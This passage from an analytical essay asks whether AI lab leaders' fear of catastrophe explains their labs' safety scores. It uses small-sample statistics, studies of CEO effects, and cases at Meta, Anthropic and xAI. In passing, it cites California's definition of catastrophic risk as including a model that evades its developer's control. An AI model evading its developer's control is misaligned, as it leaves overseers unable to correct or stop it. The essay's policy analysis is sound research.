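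Differences between countries can produce much of the gap even if leaders' beliefs have no effect. When xAI and Z.ai are both counted as concerned, 80% of concerned companies are American, compared with 25% of unconcerned ones. If being American raised a company's score by 0.9 for reasons unrelated to its leader, such as local law or industry practice, country alone would create a gap of (0.80 − 0.25) × 0.9, or about 0.5. That is just over half of the observed 0.95.

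The usual remedy is to shuffle the stickers only within each region, so that four of the five American companies and one of the four others always get one. This leaves 5 × 4 = 20 arrangements. Five of them do as well as the real one, so the p-value rises from 0.056 to 0.25.

Controlling for the lab's age as well removes xAI from the American group. Meta has the lowest score of the remaining four, which would happen by chance one time in four. Adding a third control, for backing by a rich internet company, leaves only Google DeepMind and Meta. A single pair would match the prediction by chance half the time, and SaferAI's ratings put these two in the opposite order.

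The researcher should not hold constant anything that a leader's fear may itself change. Fear might cause a lab to hire more safety staff, for example, or to answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. If it does, comparing only labs with equally large safety teams would hide part of the effect the researcher is looking for. So the researcher needs a theory of what fear changes before choosing the controls, and nine companies are too few to infer one from the data.

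### Nine labs are not nine separate trials

Shuffling labels also treats each company as a separate trial, but these companies share a history. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and Musk co-founded OpenAI before starting xAI. If Anthropic and OpenAI are both careful because the same small group shaped their early habits, they provide less evidence than two unrelated companies would.

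The labs also change course together. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses of their models but reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. All four have also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. Within days of each other, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, on condition that other well-funded companies in several countries stopped at the same time. A researcher can't treat a policy that explicitly depends on rivals' policies as independent evidence about one leader.

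Merging related companies gives a rough sense of how much this matters. Counting Anthropic and OpenAI as one unit with their average score leaves eight units, two of them concerned, and raises the p-value from 1/84 to 1/28, or 0.036. Adding Google DeepMind to that unit leaves seven units and raises the p-value to 1/7, but this probably goes too far, because Google DeepMind has a separate origin and a different owner. The true figure depends on how much the labs influence one another, which nobody has measured.

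### How strong a link would have to be

A researcher could replace the yes-or-no labels by asking each leader for a probability of catastrophe, then calculate the Pearson correlation between these probabilities and the scores. With nine companies, the correlation would have to reach 0.67 to be significant at the two-sided 5% level. With only the five American companies, it would have to reach 0.88. These thresholds are *t*/√(*t*² + *n* − 2), where *n* is the number of companies and *t*, taken from a standard table, is 2.365 for nine companies and 3.182 for five.

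These thresholds are demanding because belief would have to account for 44% of the variation in scores among nine companies, or 77% among five (the share is the square of the correlation). If the true correlation were 0.5, which would be a large effect for one person's opinion to have on a big company, a study of nine companies would miss it about three times in four. When such a study did detect a correlation, its estimate would be at least 0.67, exaggerating the link.

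Scoring a concerned company as 1 and an unconcerned one as 0 turns the four groupings in the table into correlations of 0.92, 0.70, 0.59 and, for the American companies alone, 0.32. Only the first two are statistically significant. A sample this small would miss most realistic effects, so the other two results are not evidence that belief makes no difference.

### Can a few cases show a cause?

Social scientists have argued for decades about what a comparison of a few cases can show, because there have been only a few great revolutions or world wars to compare. Many of them borrowed two methods from the philosopher John Stuart Mill. The method of agreement looks for what cases with the same outcome have in common. For example, all three labs that score above 2 have leaders who have warned of catastrophe. The method of difference takes cases that differ in only one respect and attributes any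 difference in outcome to it, as one might try to do with Google DeepMind and Meta.

Lieberson objected in *Small N's and big conclusions* that these methods work only if a cause always produces its effect, the researcher measures everything without error, there is only one cause, and causes do not interact.

AI labs violate all four assumptions. xAI's F is enough to refute a claim that fear always produces careful conduct. Measurement error is large enough for two scorecards to disagree about Google DeepMind and Meta. Conduct depends on law, money and competition as well as belief. These causes probably interact too, since a frightened leader can build a good safety team only if the company can pay for one. Kurzman (2025), in *The strange career of Millian methods in comparative social science*, adds that Mill explicitly rejected using these methods to study society and preferred deductive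 methods, closer to those of astronomy.

If we drop the assumption that fear always works, a single exception such as xAI no longer refutes the claim, which becomes only that labs with worried leaders are more likely to be careful. The scores fit this weaker claim, since three of the five labs with concerned leaders score above 2 and none of the other four do. But if the three high scores were distributed at random among the nine labs, all three would fall among those five in ten of the 84 possible arrangements, or 12% of the time, so a handful of successes no longer does much to support the claim.

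In *Strategies of Causal Inference in Small-N Analysis*, Mahoney (2000) distinguishes three ways to look for causes in a small number of cases: sorting the cases into categories, ranking them, and examining what happened within each one. The comparisons so far have sorted and ranked companies. Lieberson's critics consider the third method more promising.

### Does splitting a lab into parts help?

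A common reply to Lieberson is that one case can provide many observations. A study of India, for instance, can compare its states, and a study of an AI lab can look at many parts of its conduct. The Index already grades each lab in six domains, so nine labs provide 54 grades.

A lab that does well in one domain usually does well in the others, so the 54 grades are not independent. An ordinary statistical test that treats them as independent overstates the evidence. With xAI and Z.ai counted as concerned, it gives a one-sided p-value below one in 10,000. When the published letters are converted to numbers, the correlation between two grades for the same lab is about 0.71. For *m* labs with *k* grades each and a correlation of ρ, the number of independent grades that would carry the same information is *mk*/(1 + (*k* − 1)ρ). For nine labs with six grades each, that is 54/(1 + 5 × 0.71), or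 about 12.

More grades per lab would hardly help. As *k* grows, the formula approaches *m*/ρ, so even a thousand grades per lab would be equivalent to fewer than 13 independent grades in total. Because all of a lab's grades share one leader, the correct test keeps each lab's six grades together and shuffles whole labs, which gives 8/126. This is slightly weaker evidence than the 7/126 from the overall scores, because rounding to letter grades puts Alibaba Cloud ahead of Z.ai.

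Splitting a lab's score into domains is more useful when the domains test different predictions. If leaders' beliefs explain the concerned labs' lead, it should be clearly larger in Risk Assessment, Safety Frameworks and Existential Safety than in Current Harms, which covers issues such as privacy and watermarks that have little to do with fear of extinction. With xAI and Z.ai again in the concerned group, the lead averages 1.02 points in those three domains and 0.91 in Current Harms.

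That small difference suggests that much of the lead comes from something general, such as money, competence or openness. The test isn't conclusive, because all the unconcerned labs and two of the concerned ones got an F in Existential Safety, the lowest possible grade, so the true lead there may be larger. Still, this comparison is more informative than the other 54-grade calculation, because the claim could easily have passed it and didn't.

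### Tracing a single decision

The other reply to Lieberson is process tracing, in which a researcher reconstructs how one decision came about. A detective doesn't need 50 similar murders to work out who committed this one. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts clues by what they can establish, and Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model shows how his four tests would work on a lab:

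- A straw-in-the-wind test makes an explanation a little more or less likely. Amodei's public warnings about moving too fast are a clue of this kind.
- A hoop test can rule an explanation out but can't confirm it. If the company had settled on the delay before Amodei heard about it, his fear didn't cause it. If he knew beforehand, other explanations remain possible.
- A smoking-gun test can confirm an explanation, but failing it does little harm. An example would be a dated message in which managers ask to start on time and Amodei refuses because he fears losing control of the model.
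- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and rules out the rest. Single clues this good are rare in social science, so researchers usually have to combine several.

Collier illustrates the combination with a Sherlock Holmes story about a dead racehorse trainer. Someone had drugged the stable boy with opium hidden in a curry, which only a member of the trainer's household could have done. This cleared the main suspect, an outsider. The trainer couldn't have shattered his own skull, so Holmes concluded that the horse had kicked him. The clues against the horse were weak on their own and became convincing only after Holmes had ruled out the other suspects.

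In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) think that sorting clues into types is unnecessary. They ask how much more likely each clue would be under one explanation than under a specific rival, and express the answer in decibels, the unit used for loudness. A clue ten times more likely under one explanation counts for 10 decibels in that explanation's favour, and a clue a hundred times more likely counts for 20. The researcher adds up the decibels from all the clues.

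Fairfield and Charman apply this to a 2005 reform in Chile that abolished a tax break for the rich. Fairfield's explanation was that the president had publicly dared the right-wing opposition, during an election campaign, to act on its complaints about inequality. One rival explanation was that Chile's political institutions encourage consensus. Informants said that the opposition had blocked the same reform several times before, although the institutions hadn't changed. Fairfield and Charman judged this evidence to be worth 30 decibels against the consensus explanation, but only 3 against another rival, that the opposition's wealthy supporters no longer had much to lose. Later remarks by the president and a finance official added 10 decibels against each rival. If the explanations start out equally likely, this evidence makes Fairfield's 10,000 times as likely as the consensus explanation,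 but only about 20 times as likely as the one about wealthy supporters.

One rival explanation for Anthropic's delay might be that the company wasn't ready to start training anyway. To use invented figures, suppose Amodei would give safety as the reason 95% of the time if fear drove the decision, and 70% of the time if it didn't. His essay then provides only 1.3 decibels of evidence. A colleague who repeats the explanation in an interview adds almost nothing, because a colleague would probably repeat it either way. Fairfield and Charman insist that researchers ask how surprising each new clue is given the earlier ones, because otherwise they will count the same story several times. In the same example, a message showing that the computers were ready and that Amodei overruled people who wanted to use them might be 20 times likelier if fear was the cause, and so provide 13 decibels.

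The method also requires the researcher to specify which fear is being tested. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. This was an expensive decision by a company with a worried leader, so a simple tally would count it in favour of the claim. But someone who dismissed the risk of extinction could object to mass surveillance just as strongly.

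Fairfield and Charman acknowledge weaknesses in their method. Nobody can derive the probabilities from a theory, so different researchers will choose different numbers, and small changes can reverse the result when clues conflict. The analysis is also slow, and their treatment of the Chilean reform ran longer than Fairfield's original article, which covered three other cases as well. The explanations also have to exclude one another, but real decisions often have several motives. They suggest splitting such cases into finer options, such as mostly fear, mostly convenience, or both about equally.

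Tracing can work with only a few labs because its evidence comes from inside individual decisions, and each lab makes many. It is still subject to disclosure bias, since the company controls the emails and minutes. A researcher who traced only the decisions a company was happy to discuss would mostly find sincere and careful leaders. A better method would be to pick the decisions by a fixed rule, such as every major model release in a given year, and ask for the records of all of them.

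Decisions on which the leader and the staff disagreed would be the most informative. If everyone at Anthropic wanted to delay training, a sceptic in Amodei's job might also have agreed, so Amodei's fear may have made no difference. His fear probably did affect the outcome if he insisted on the delay against his managers' advice. A record of Zuckerberg or Mensch rejecting a precaution requested by their own safety staff would be equally valuable evidence.

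## How studies of other firms isolate a leader's effect

Economists have long tried to separate a chief executive's effect on a company from what the company would have done anyway. They can compare hundreds or thousands of companies, so they can use designs that a study of nine labs can only approximate. No published study appears to have applied these designs to the safety conduct of AI companies.

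### Managers who change firms

If a careful lab has only ever had one leader, nobody can tell whether the care comes from the leader or the lab. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, got round this problem by following executives who moved. They found slightly over 500 top managers who had spent at least three years at each of two or more large American firms between 1969 and 1999. For each corporate policy, such as how much debt a firm carried, they fitted an equation of this form:

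policy = year effect + firm effect + *β* × (the firm's current circumstances) + manager effect + error

The year effect captures anything that affected all firms at once, and the firm effect captures a firm's lasting practices. The manager effect is the remaining variation associated with the same person at both employers.

The share of variation that the equations explained rose by more than four percentage points on average when manager effects were added, after a correction for the extra variables. For acquisitions, it rose by about 11 points. The firms bought about 0.7 companies a year. When managers are ranked by their effect on that number, the one a quarter of the way up lowered it by 0.49, and the one three quarters of the way up raised it by 0.44.

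But a board that has already decided to buy its rivals may hire a manager known for buying rivals. Bertrand and Schoar tested for this by pretending that each manager had joined the second firm three years early. If the change was already under way, it should have appeared in those years, but they found almost no sign of it. They acknowledge that a board could also plan a change and wait for the new manager to arrive before starting it. Because firms do not choose managers at random, Bertrand and Schoar do not claim to have estimated a causal effect.

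Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013) pressed this objection in *Managers with and without Style*. They compared chief executive departures that were outside the board's control, such as deaths, with departures that may have reflected what was happening at the firm. Firms made unusually large policy changes after the second kind of departure but not after the first. *Managers Who Lack Style* (Small, 2011), a summary of an early draft, gives the sample as 8,615 firms from 1990 to 2007. The researchers found no significant abnormal change in growth, investment, debt or profitability after deaths, ill health and natural retirements.

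Fee and colleagues also found that managers did not carry a style from one employer to the next, and they considered the usual statistical test for manager effects unsuitable. Other researchers later reassigned managers in the data at random to firms where they had never worked, and the apparent styles were generally as strong as with the real assignments.

Leaders may still matter. Firms changed more after chosen departures when the board probably had more candidates to pick from. Fee and colleagues take this as a sign that boards look for a leader who will make the changes they want, and that the leader then makes them. If a lab's board replaced a worried chief executive with a relaxed one to get faster releases, releases might have sped up under the old leader too.

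To copy Bertrand and Schoar's method, a researcher would need people who had led two labs. Musk and Amodei were both at OpenAI before they started their own labs, but nobody else has ever run xAI or Anthropic, so the equation can't separate either founder's effect from his firm's. Including heads of research and safety would provide more cases. Bertrand and Schoar also included other executives, and only 117 of their managers moved from one chief executive's job to another. But a study of labs that did this would measure how much those people matter, rather than the chief executive.

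### Leaders removed by chance

When a leader dies in office, the change of leader is not the board's decision. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) used such deaths to study countries. They looked at the 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000 and for whom they had enough economic data. They left out assassinations, which might have happened because the country was already changing. They compared economic growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after it.

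The average change was almost exactly zero, because some countries grew faster after losing a leader and others more slowly. So Jones and Olken asked whether the changes were unusually large in either direction. If a country's yearly growth has variance σ², its average over *T* years has variance σ²/*T*, and the difference between two such averages has variance 2σ²/*T*. They squared each country's change, divided it by 2σ²/*T*, and averaged the results over all the deaths. This average, *J*, should be about 1 if leaders make no difference, but it was 1.31.

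If successive leaders are unrelated in quality, the effect of a leader one standard deviation better is √((*J* − 1)σ²/*T*). Yearly growth in these countries had a standard deviation (σ) of about 6 percentage points, so with *T* = 5 the effect is √(0.31 × 36/5), or about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. When the researchers pretended the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, the effect disappeared, as it should have.

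The effect came from autocracies, and it was especially strong where the ruler faced no political parties or legislature. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies, but their sample included only 22 democratic leaders, so they could easily have missed one. *Leader Value Added* notes that finding such an effect reveals little about any particular leader. A similar result for AI labs would show that it matters who runs them, but not whether Amodei has made Anthropic safer.

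Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2026), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, studied 449 chief executives of listed American companies who died between 1980 and 2012, 152 of them suddenly. In the four days around the announcement of a sudden death, share prices fell by an average of about 1%, which is not statistically significant, but in a tenth of the cases they fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth they rose by at least 11%. Profitability also hardly changed on average, but at individual companies it moved unusually far in both directions.

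Fee and colleagues may have found so little because their sample of 109 deaths combined sudden ones with those that followed an illness. Jenter and colleagues find unusually large swings in profitability only after sudden deaths. A long illness may give a company time to arrange a smoother handover, or it may harm the company well before the death.

Investors reacted most strongly to the deaths of founders. Share prices fell by an average of 5.9% when a young founder died suddenly and rose by 7.0% when an old one did. Founders lead most of the nine labs, so these figures are some reason to expect that the leader matters there too, at least for the company's value.

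Chief executives fall ill much more often than they die. In *Do CEOs Matter?*, Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020) matched hospital records to the chief executives of 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. A chief executive's ten-day hospital stay cut the firm's operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average level. Hospital stays by other senior managers had about half the effect.

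A failing business might make its boss ill, so Bennedsen and colleagues repeated the analysis using only illnesses that medical research does not link to stress. A boss might also put off treatment until a quiet period, so they used only the deadliest diseases, for which few people would wait. Executives might rush back to work because business is good, so the researchers used the typical length of stay for each illness across Denmark instead of the executive's own. The result held in all three checks.

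The main advantage of studying hospital stays is that they are more common than deaths. *Evaluating the Impact of The Boss* (2012), an earlier draft, reports that a chief executive spent at least one day in hospital in 6.5% of the yearly records, spent at least five days there in 2.1%, and died in only 0.2%. If the heads of the nine labs fell ill and died at the same rates, there would be about six hospital stays in ten years, two of them lasting five days or more, and one death about every 55 years. Stays shorter than five days had no significant effect in that draft, so a researcher would have two useful cases at best. The firms in the draft were also small, with average sales of about $25 million a year, and a large lab may cope better without its boss.

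The main problem, which more cases would not solve, is that a short absence shows how much a leader's effort matters, while the claim about AI labs concerns what the leader believes. Profits fall when the boss is in hospital because nobody is doing the boss's work properly. But the lab's safety policies stay in force during those ten days, and everyone still knows what the boss wants.

A leader's death removes their beliefs from the firm, but it also removes their skill, temperament and contacts. It can show the effect of beliefs only if the successor thinks differently, and successors often don't. Jones and Olken point out that their test can miss a real effect when successive leaders are alike. If Anthropic had to replace Amodei, its board would probably look for somebody just as worried about AI risk. If the lab then carried on as before, we would learn nothing about whether that worry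 affects its conduct.

A study of labs should also specify the expected direction of any change in conduct. If leaders' beliefs explain conduct, a lab that replaces a worried leader with a sceptic should become less careful, and a lab that does the reverse should become more careful. Averaging the two changes would hide the effect, just as averaging hid the effect of dictators on growth.

### Values recorded before the job

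Chin, Hambrick and Treviño (2013), in *Political Ideologies of CEOs*, come closer to the question about AI because they measured what leaders value. They recorded the political donations that 249 American chief executives made in the ten years before taking the job. They then looked at corporate social responsibility, meaning how a company treats its staff, the environment and society in general.

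Companies whose chief executives had donated to the left made more progress on social responsibility than companies whose chief executives had donated to the right. The difference was larger when the chief executive had more power. Conservative chief executives also tended to pursue social responsibility only when recent profits allowed it, while liberal chief executives' efforts depended less on profits.

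Holding the top job can't have influenced donations an executive made before taking it. But an executive who rose through the same company may have picked up its outlook, and a board that wants a more responsible company may prefer a liberal. *Red, blue, and purple firms* found that the donations of ordinary employees predict social responsibility too, so a liberal chief executive may simply be a sign of a liberal workforce. Some later studies found no link between a chief executive's politics and social responsibility.

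This design is the easiest to copy for AI. A researcher could collect everything each leader wrote, signed or paid for in the ten years before taking over a lab, and ask people who don't know the labs' scores to rate how worried the leader was. Doing the same for a sample of each lab's early employees would help separate Amodei's worry from that of the people who followed him to Anthropic.

A sample of nine labs would still be far too small. A correlation between values and conduct has to reach about 0.12 to be statistically significant with 249 companies, but 0.67 with nine.

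Their finding about power agrees with the results for autocrats and with the Danish study, which found large effects in family firms and in firms without boards. It also suggests a sharper prediction for the labs. If leaders' values matter most when nobody can overrule them, fear of AI should influence xAI, which Musk controls, more than Google DeepMind, where Hassabis answers to Pichai. In fact, Google DeepMind scores far higher than xAI on the AI Safety Index. Two labs can't refute a tendency found in hundreds of firms, but anyone who blames Google's lapses on Hassabis lacking the final word has to explain why xAI scores lower even though Musk controls it.

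### Fathers of daughters

Political donations are still a choice, and whatever makes a person donate might also affect how they run a company. Cronqvist and Yu (2017), in *Shaped by Their Daughters*, looked for an influence on leaders' values that leaders don't choose. They reasoned that parents take on some of their children's concerns, and that women on average care more about other people's welfare. Having a daughter would then make a chief executive slightly more inclined towards social responsibility.

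Cronqvist and Yu traced 1,084 children of 416 chief executives who ran companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, between 1992 and 2012. Companies whose chief executive had a daughter scored about 9.1% higher on social responsibility than the median company, which is about a quarter of the effect of having a female chief executive. The estimate was similar when they looked only at changes of chief executive within the same company, so lasting differences between companies are unlikely to explain it.

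Although the sex of each child is random, parents who badly want a girl may keep having children until they get one, and that wish might go with other values. Cronqvist and Yu therefore repeated the test using only whether the first child was a girl. They also compared executives with the same political preferences, to check that politics did not explain the apparent effect of daughters. They could not find family details for every chief executive. They report that the result is robust to this, but executives who talk publicly about their children may differ from those who don't.

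The two studies of values, by Chin and colleagues and by Cronqvist and Yu, have a weakness that the studies of profits mostly avoid. Both measured social responsibility with scores from the same outside rating firm, KLD, and raters often disagree about the same company. If KLD's errors are unrelated to the chief executive's values, they only add noise, and a sample of several hundred companies is large enough to detect an effect despite it. But a liberal chief executive, or one with a daughter, may also publicise the company's good works more eagerly, which would raise its ratings without any change in how it treats anyone.

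This problem is worse in AI. Even a perfect substitute for daughters would not help much if the researcher measured conduct by the AI Safety Index's overall score, because leaders can raise that score by voicing fear.

A substitute would have to be an event that makes some leaders more afraid of AI by chance and affects their labs' safety in no other way, and no such event is obvious. Frightening incidents don't qualify, because they also show engineers what to fix. Researchers could instead invite a randomly chosen half of a group of executives to a private briefing on catastrophic risks. They would need several hundred companies, so most would have to be firms that build products on other companies' models. A result for those firms might not hold for Anthropic or Mistral.

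Even with a good substitute, nine labs would be too few to detect an effect as small as the daughter effect. The median lab scored 0.88 on the Summer 2026 Index, so a 9.1% effect would be 0.08 points. Scores shift by more than that between editions when the reviewers or the questions change.

### Luck that looks like leadership

Many studies of chief executives try only to measure how much of the variation in company performance is associated with who is in charge. They split the variation into parts for the year, the industry, the company and the chief executive, and call the last part the CEO effect. In *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects*, Fitza (2014) asked how large the measured CEO effect would be if chief executives made no difference.

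Even if leaders had no effect on profits, they would appear to explain some of the variation. Suppose 100 chief executives each serve for five years and roll dice to set each year's profits. Their five-year averages will differ by luck alone. With *C* leaders and *N* yearly results, differences between leaders will appear to explain, on average, (*C* − 1)/(*N* − 1) of the variation. Here that is 99/499, or about 20%. If each leader serves for only two years, it is 99/199, or about 50%, because good and bad luck have less time to cancel out.

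Fitza studied the 1,500 largest American firms from 1993 to 2012, according to Carrier Management (2015). Fierce Healthcare's *The 'CEO effect' overblown, researcher says* reports that he attributed more than 70% of the apparent CEO effect to luck and blamed this on the short time most chief executives stay in the job.

Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, replicated Fitza's findings but argued that his method substantially overstates the role of chance. They preferred multilevel models, which estimate how much leaders differ as a group instead of taking each leader's average at face value. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that more advanced methods do not avoid the problem he had identified.

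Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023) later applied another technique, known for producing large CEO effects, to a much bigger American sample in *The "CEO in context" technique revisited*. They also found a large effect, but it shrank markedly when they corrected for the number of variables in the model. Bertrand and Schoar had made that correction from the start, so chance alone would not produce their four points. However, the correction does not remove lasting luck, such as a boom that runs for most of one executive's tenure, which can still look like talent.

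The same arithmetic applies to safety scores. Eight labs appear in both the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions of the Index, which gives 16 scores. If the scores were random noise, knowing the lab would appear to explain 7/15 of the variation on average, or 47%. It explains about 96%, so the differences between labs are much too stable to be noise. Some of that stability may come from the reviewers, since six of them graded both editions and could have repeated their misjudgements. The rest comes from the labs or their leaders, and we can't separate the two from a lab's scores while the same person stays in charge.

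## Changes within a single lab

A within-lab comparison looks at one company before and after a change in its leader, the leader's beliefs or the company's circumstances. Without such a change, a researcher can't separate the leader's effect from the lab's. Meta, Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI all went through changes of this kind in 2025 and 2026.

Suppose a lab's score in any year is a sum of four parts:

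score = lasting traits of the lab + events that affect every lab that year + *β* × the leader's worry + error

Here *β* is the effect of worry on the score, which the researcher wants to know. Subtracting an earlier score from a later one removes the effects of lasting traits, because both scores contain them. Meta was an American company that grew out of a social network in both years, so neither fact can explain a change by itself. Lasting errors also cancel, so if a reviewer always marks Anthropic half a grade too high, the change in its score is still right. Random errors grow, however. If each score is typically off by 0.1, the difference between two scores is typically off by 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14.

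The subtraction does not remove the effects of the year's events or of anything else that changed at the lab. A lasting trait can also start to have a larger effect. For example, Meta did business in California before and after 1 January 2026, but Californian law required it to publish a safety framework only from that date.

The main alternative to the belief explanation is competition. On this view, pressure from rivals, customers and regulators determines how much care a lab takes, whoever runs it. The two explanations make different predictions about what happened at the labs.

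| What changed | Prediction if leaders' fear drives conduct | Prediction if competition drives conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Meta put a more worried person in charge of AI | More care over catastrophic risks, even where no law requires it | Changes that satisfy the law or suit new products |
| Anthropic's leader sounded more alarmed | Firmer promises | Weaker promises, at rival labs too |
| xAI's leader stayed, and so did his stated fear | Steady conduct | Less care while the lab tries to catch up |
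| AI agents caused serious incidents | Worried leaders hold back before anything goes wrong | Labs hold back after an incident, or when it costs them little |

### A new head of AI at Meta

Zuckerberg put Alexandr Wang in charge of Meta's AI work in June 2025, two months after its Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers. In November, news came that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was leaving. He had long dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. By the summer of 2026, Meta had climbed from sixth to fourth on the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute credited Meta with a fuller account of how catastrophes might happen and new provisions on losing control of a model.

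Meta's rise to fourth place is not evidence that it improved. The scores of xAI and Z.ai, which had been just ahead of it, fell so far that Meta would have come fourth even with its old score.

Meta's score is more informative. The other four American labs faced the same Californian law, so the changes in their scores suggest what might have happened to Meta's without Wang. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The four scores fell by an average of 0.16 while Meta's rose by 0.22, so Meta gained 0.38 on them. Leaving out xAI, because its score fell so much, reduces the gain to 0.26. But Meta would have improved the most of the five labs one time in five by chance alone. Meta was also the only one of the five that began answering the institute's survey between the two editions.

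Another problem is that the Winter 2025 edition came out about six months after Wang arrived, so the comparison would miss any improvement he made before then. The new disclosure laws also took effect during the period the comparison covers. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control, so Meta's lawyers might have asked for the new provisions whatever Wang thought.

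Meta's release plans also changed. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be careful about which models it gave away. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can filter and monitor its use, which could improve the company's grades. Mistral, which gives models away, complained in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the Index penalises this approach. Meta's models had also become more capable, and even a sceptic would test a model more thoroughly if it could help someone attack a power grid.

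It's not clear that a worried leader replaced an unworried one. LeCun worked on long-term research and did not run the teams that built Llama. Wang had warned about bioweapons, but in January 2025 he took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war. Zuckerberg stayed, and he had enough votes to overrule everyone else at the company. He picked Wang because Meta had fallen behind, and studies of chief executives have found such deliberate changes of leader hard to interpret.

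On balance, competition explains what happened at least as well as leaders' beliefs do. Most of the visible improvement was in documents that the law now requires. Meta still got an F for Existential Safety and a D+ for Risk Assessment, and it weakened its pause pledge.

Dated drafts of Meta's framework, with the comments on them, would be the best evidence of whether Wang's beliefs shaped it. If the provisions on losing control first appeared in a lawyer's list of what California requires, Wang's beliefs were not the reason they were added. If Wang asked for something the lawyers had called unnecessary, and Meta then delayed a model because of it, that would strongly support the belief explanation.

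### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic kept the same leader, who grew more alarmed. In September 2023 it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the levels implicitly required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

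Anthropic removed this pledge in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version instead contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for the company's own safety work, and rules for risk reports that outsiders may review. An appendix covers commitments related to competitors. According to TIME, Anthropic now promises to delay development only if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

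Anthropic gave two reasons for narrowing its safety pledge. The first was that the industry had not reached the consensus about risks that the company had hoped for, as Shapero (2026) reported in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*. The second was that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the company no longer wanted to bind itself in advance.

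Meanwhile, Anthropic's warnings became more urgent. In June it proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, modelled loosely on arms control. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, did not think the proposal was genuine and suspected that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". In September Amodei wrote that labs had to slow down.

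Anthropic's promises became weaker, whereas the simplest version of the belief explanation predicted that a more frightened leader would make firmer ones. But a leader who also fears what rivals would do might weaken the pledge for that reason. RogerDearnaley illustrated this with numbers in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). If Amodei thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds very powerful AI first, but only a 60% chance if a rival does, then stopping for good would be a mistake.

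We can use the same numbers to work out when a temporary pause would make sense. Suppose a pause would raise the chance of a good outcome if Anthropic wins from 80% to 90%, but would let a rival win with probability *p*. The chance of a good outcome with a pause is then 0.9(1 − *p*) + 0.6*p*, or 0.9 − 0.3*p*, which is higher than 0.8 only if *p* is below one third. A leader with these beliefs would pause with a secure lead and carry on without one, and would write a pledge much like Anthropic's new one. Unfortunately, a leader who cared only about winning and wanted a promise that would rarely hold the lab back would write a similar pledge.

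Other labs' behaviour provides better evidence. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or dropped their pause pledges. The fears of the four labs' leaders, from Amodei to Zuckerberg, did not all change in the same direction at the same time, so a shared cause such as competition is more likely. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of AI companies and by Amodei, says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

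Legal risk may be another shared cause, alongside competition. A firm promise became riskier in 2026, when California began to fine large developers for breaking their own frameworks. A cautious lawyer might well advise a company to promise less, even if it intended to do just as much. This explains Anthropic's retreat less well than the others, because Anthropic had already put its legal obligations in a separate document.

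The weaker pledge also did not lead to less restraint, at least in 2026. Anthropic is not publicly known to have paused under the old pledge, but within ten months of dropping it, the company had paused some training and delayed its next model. A score based only on the company's policies would have fallen that same year.

Anthropic publishes every version of its policy, and by May 2026 it had revised version 3.0 three times. The marked-up changes show what it rewrote and when. To find out why, a researcher would need board papers from late 2025 and early 2026 and internal forecasts of when the next model would reach a threshold. If managers had been told that the old pledge would soon force them to stop, and the rewrite began the following week, the company probably wanted to avoid stopping. If Amodei was arguing that pausing alone was dangerous long before any model came close to a threshold,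 his beliefs are the better explanation.

### xAI's fall under the same owner

xAI's grade fell from a D to an F, although Musk ran the company and kept warning about AI throughout. His fear stayed the same, so it can't explain the fall. It may still have made xAI more careful than it would otherwise have been, while some other pressure grew stronger. Competition is an obvious candidate, since xAI was trying to catch up with richer labs.

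xAI's score fell by 0.52 points overall and by between 0.36 and 0.48 in the five domains other than Information Sharing, so lost marks for openness don't account for most of the drop. But xAI had stopped answering the institute's survey, which can lower a lab's scores in several domains. SpaceX had bought xAI two months before the institute sent out the survey. New owners often change who may answer questions from outsiders, and they can just as easily cut a safety team.

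A monthly list of xAI's safety staff would distinguish these possibilities fairly well, as would records showing who asked for more testing of each new Grok model and who refused. If the team and its tests stayed the same while a company lawyer stopped the survey, xAI mostly became more secretive. If Musk turned down his own staff's requests for more time because a rival was about to release a model, competition outweighed his fear.

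### Pauses after something went wrong

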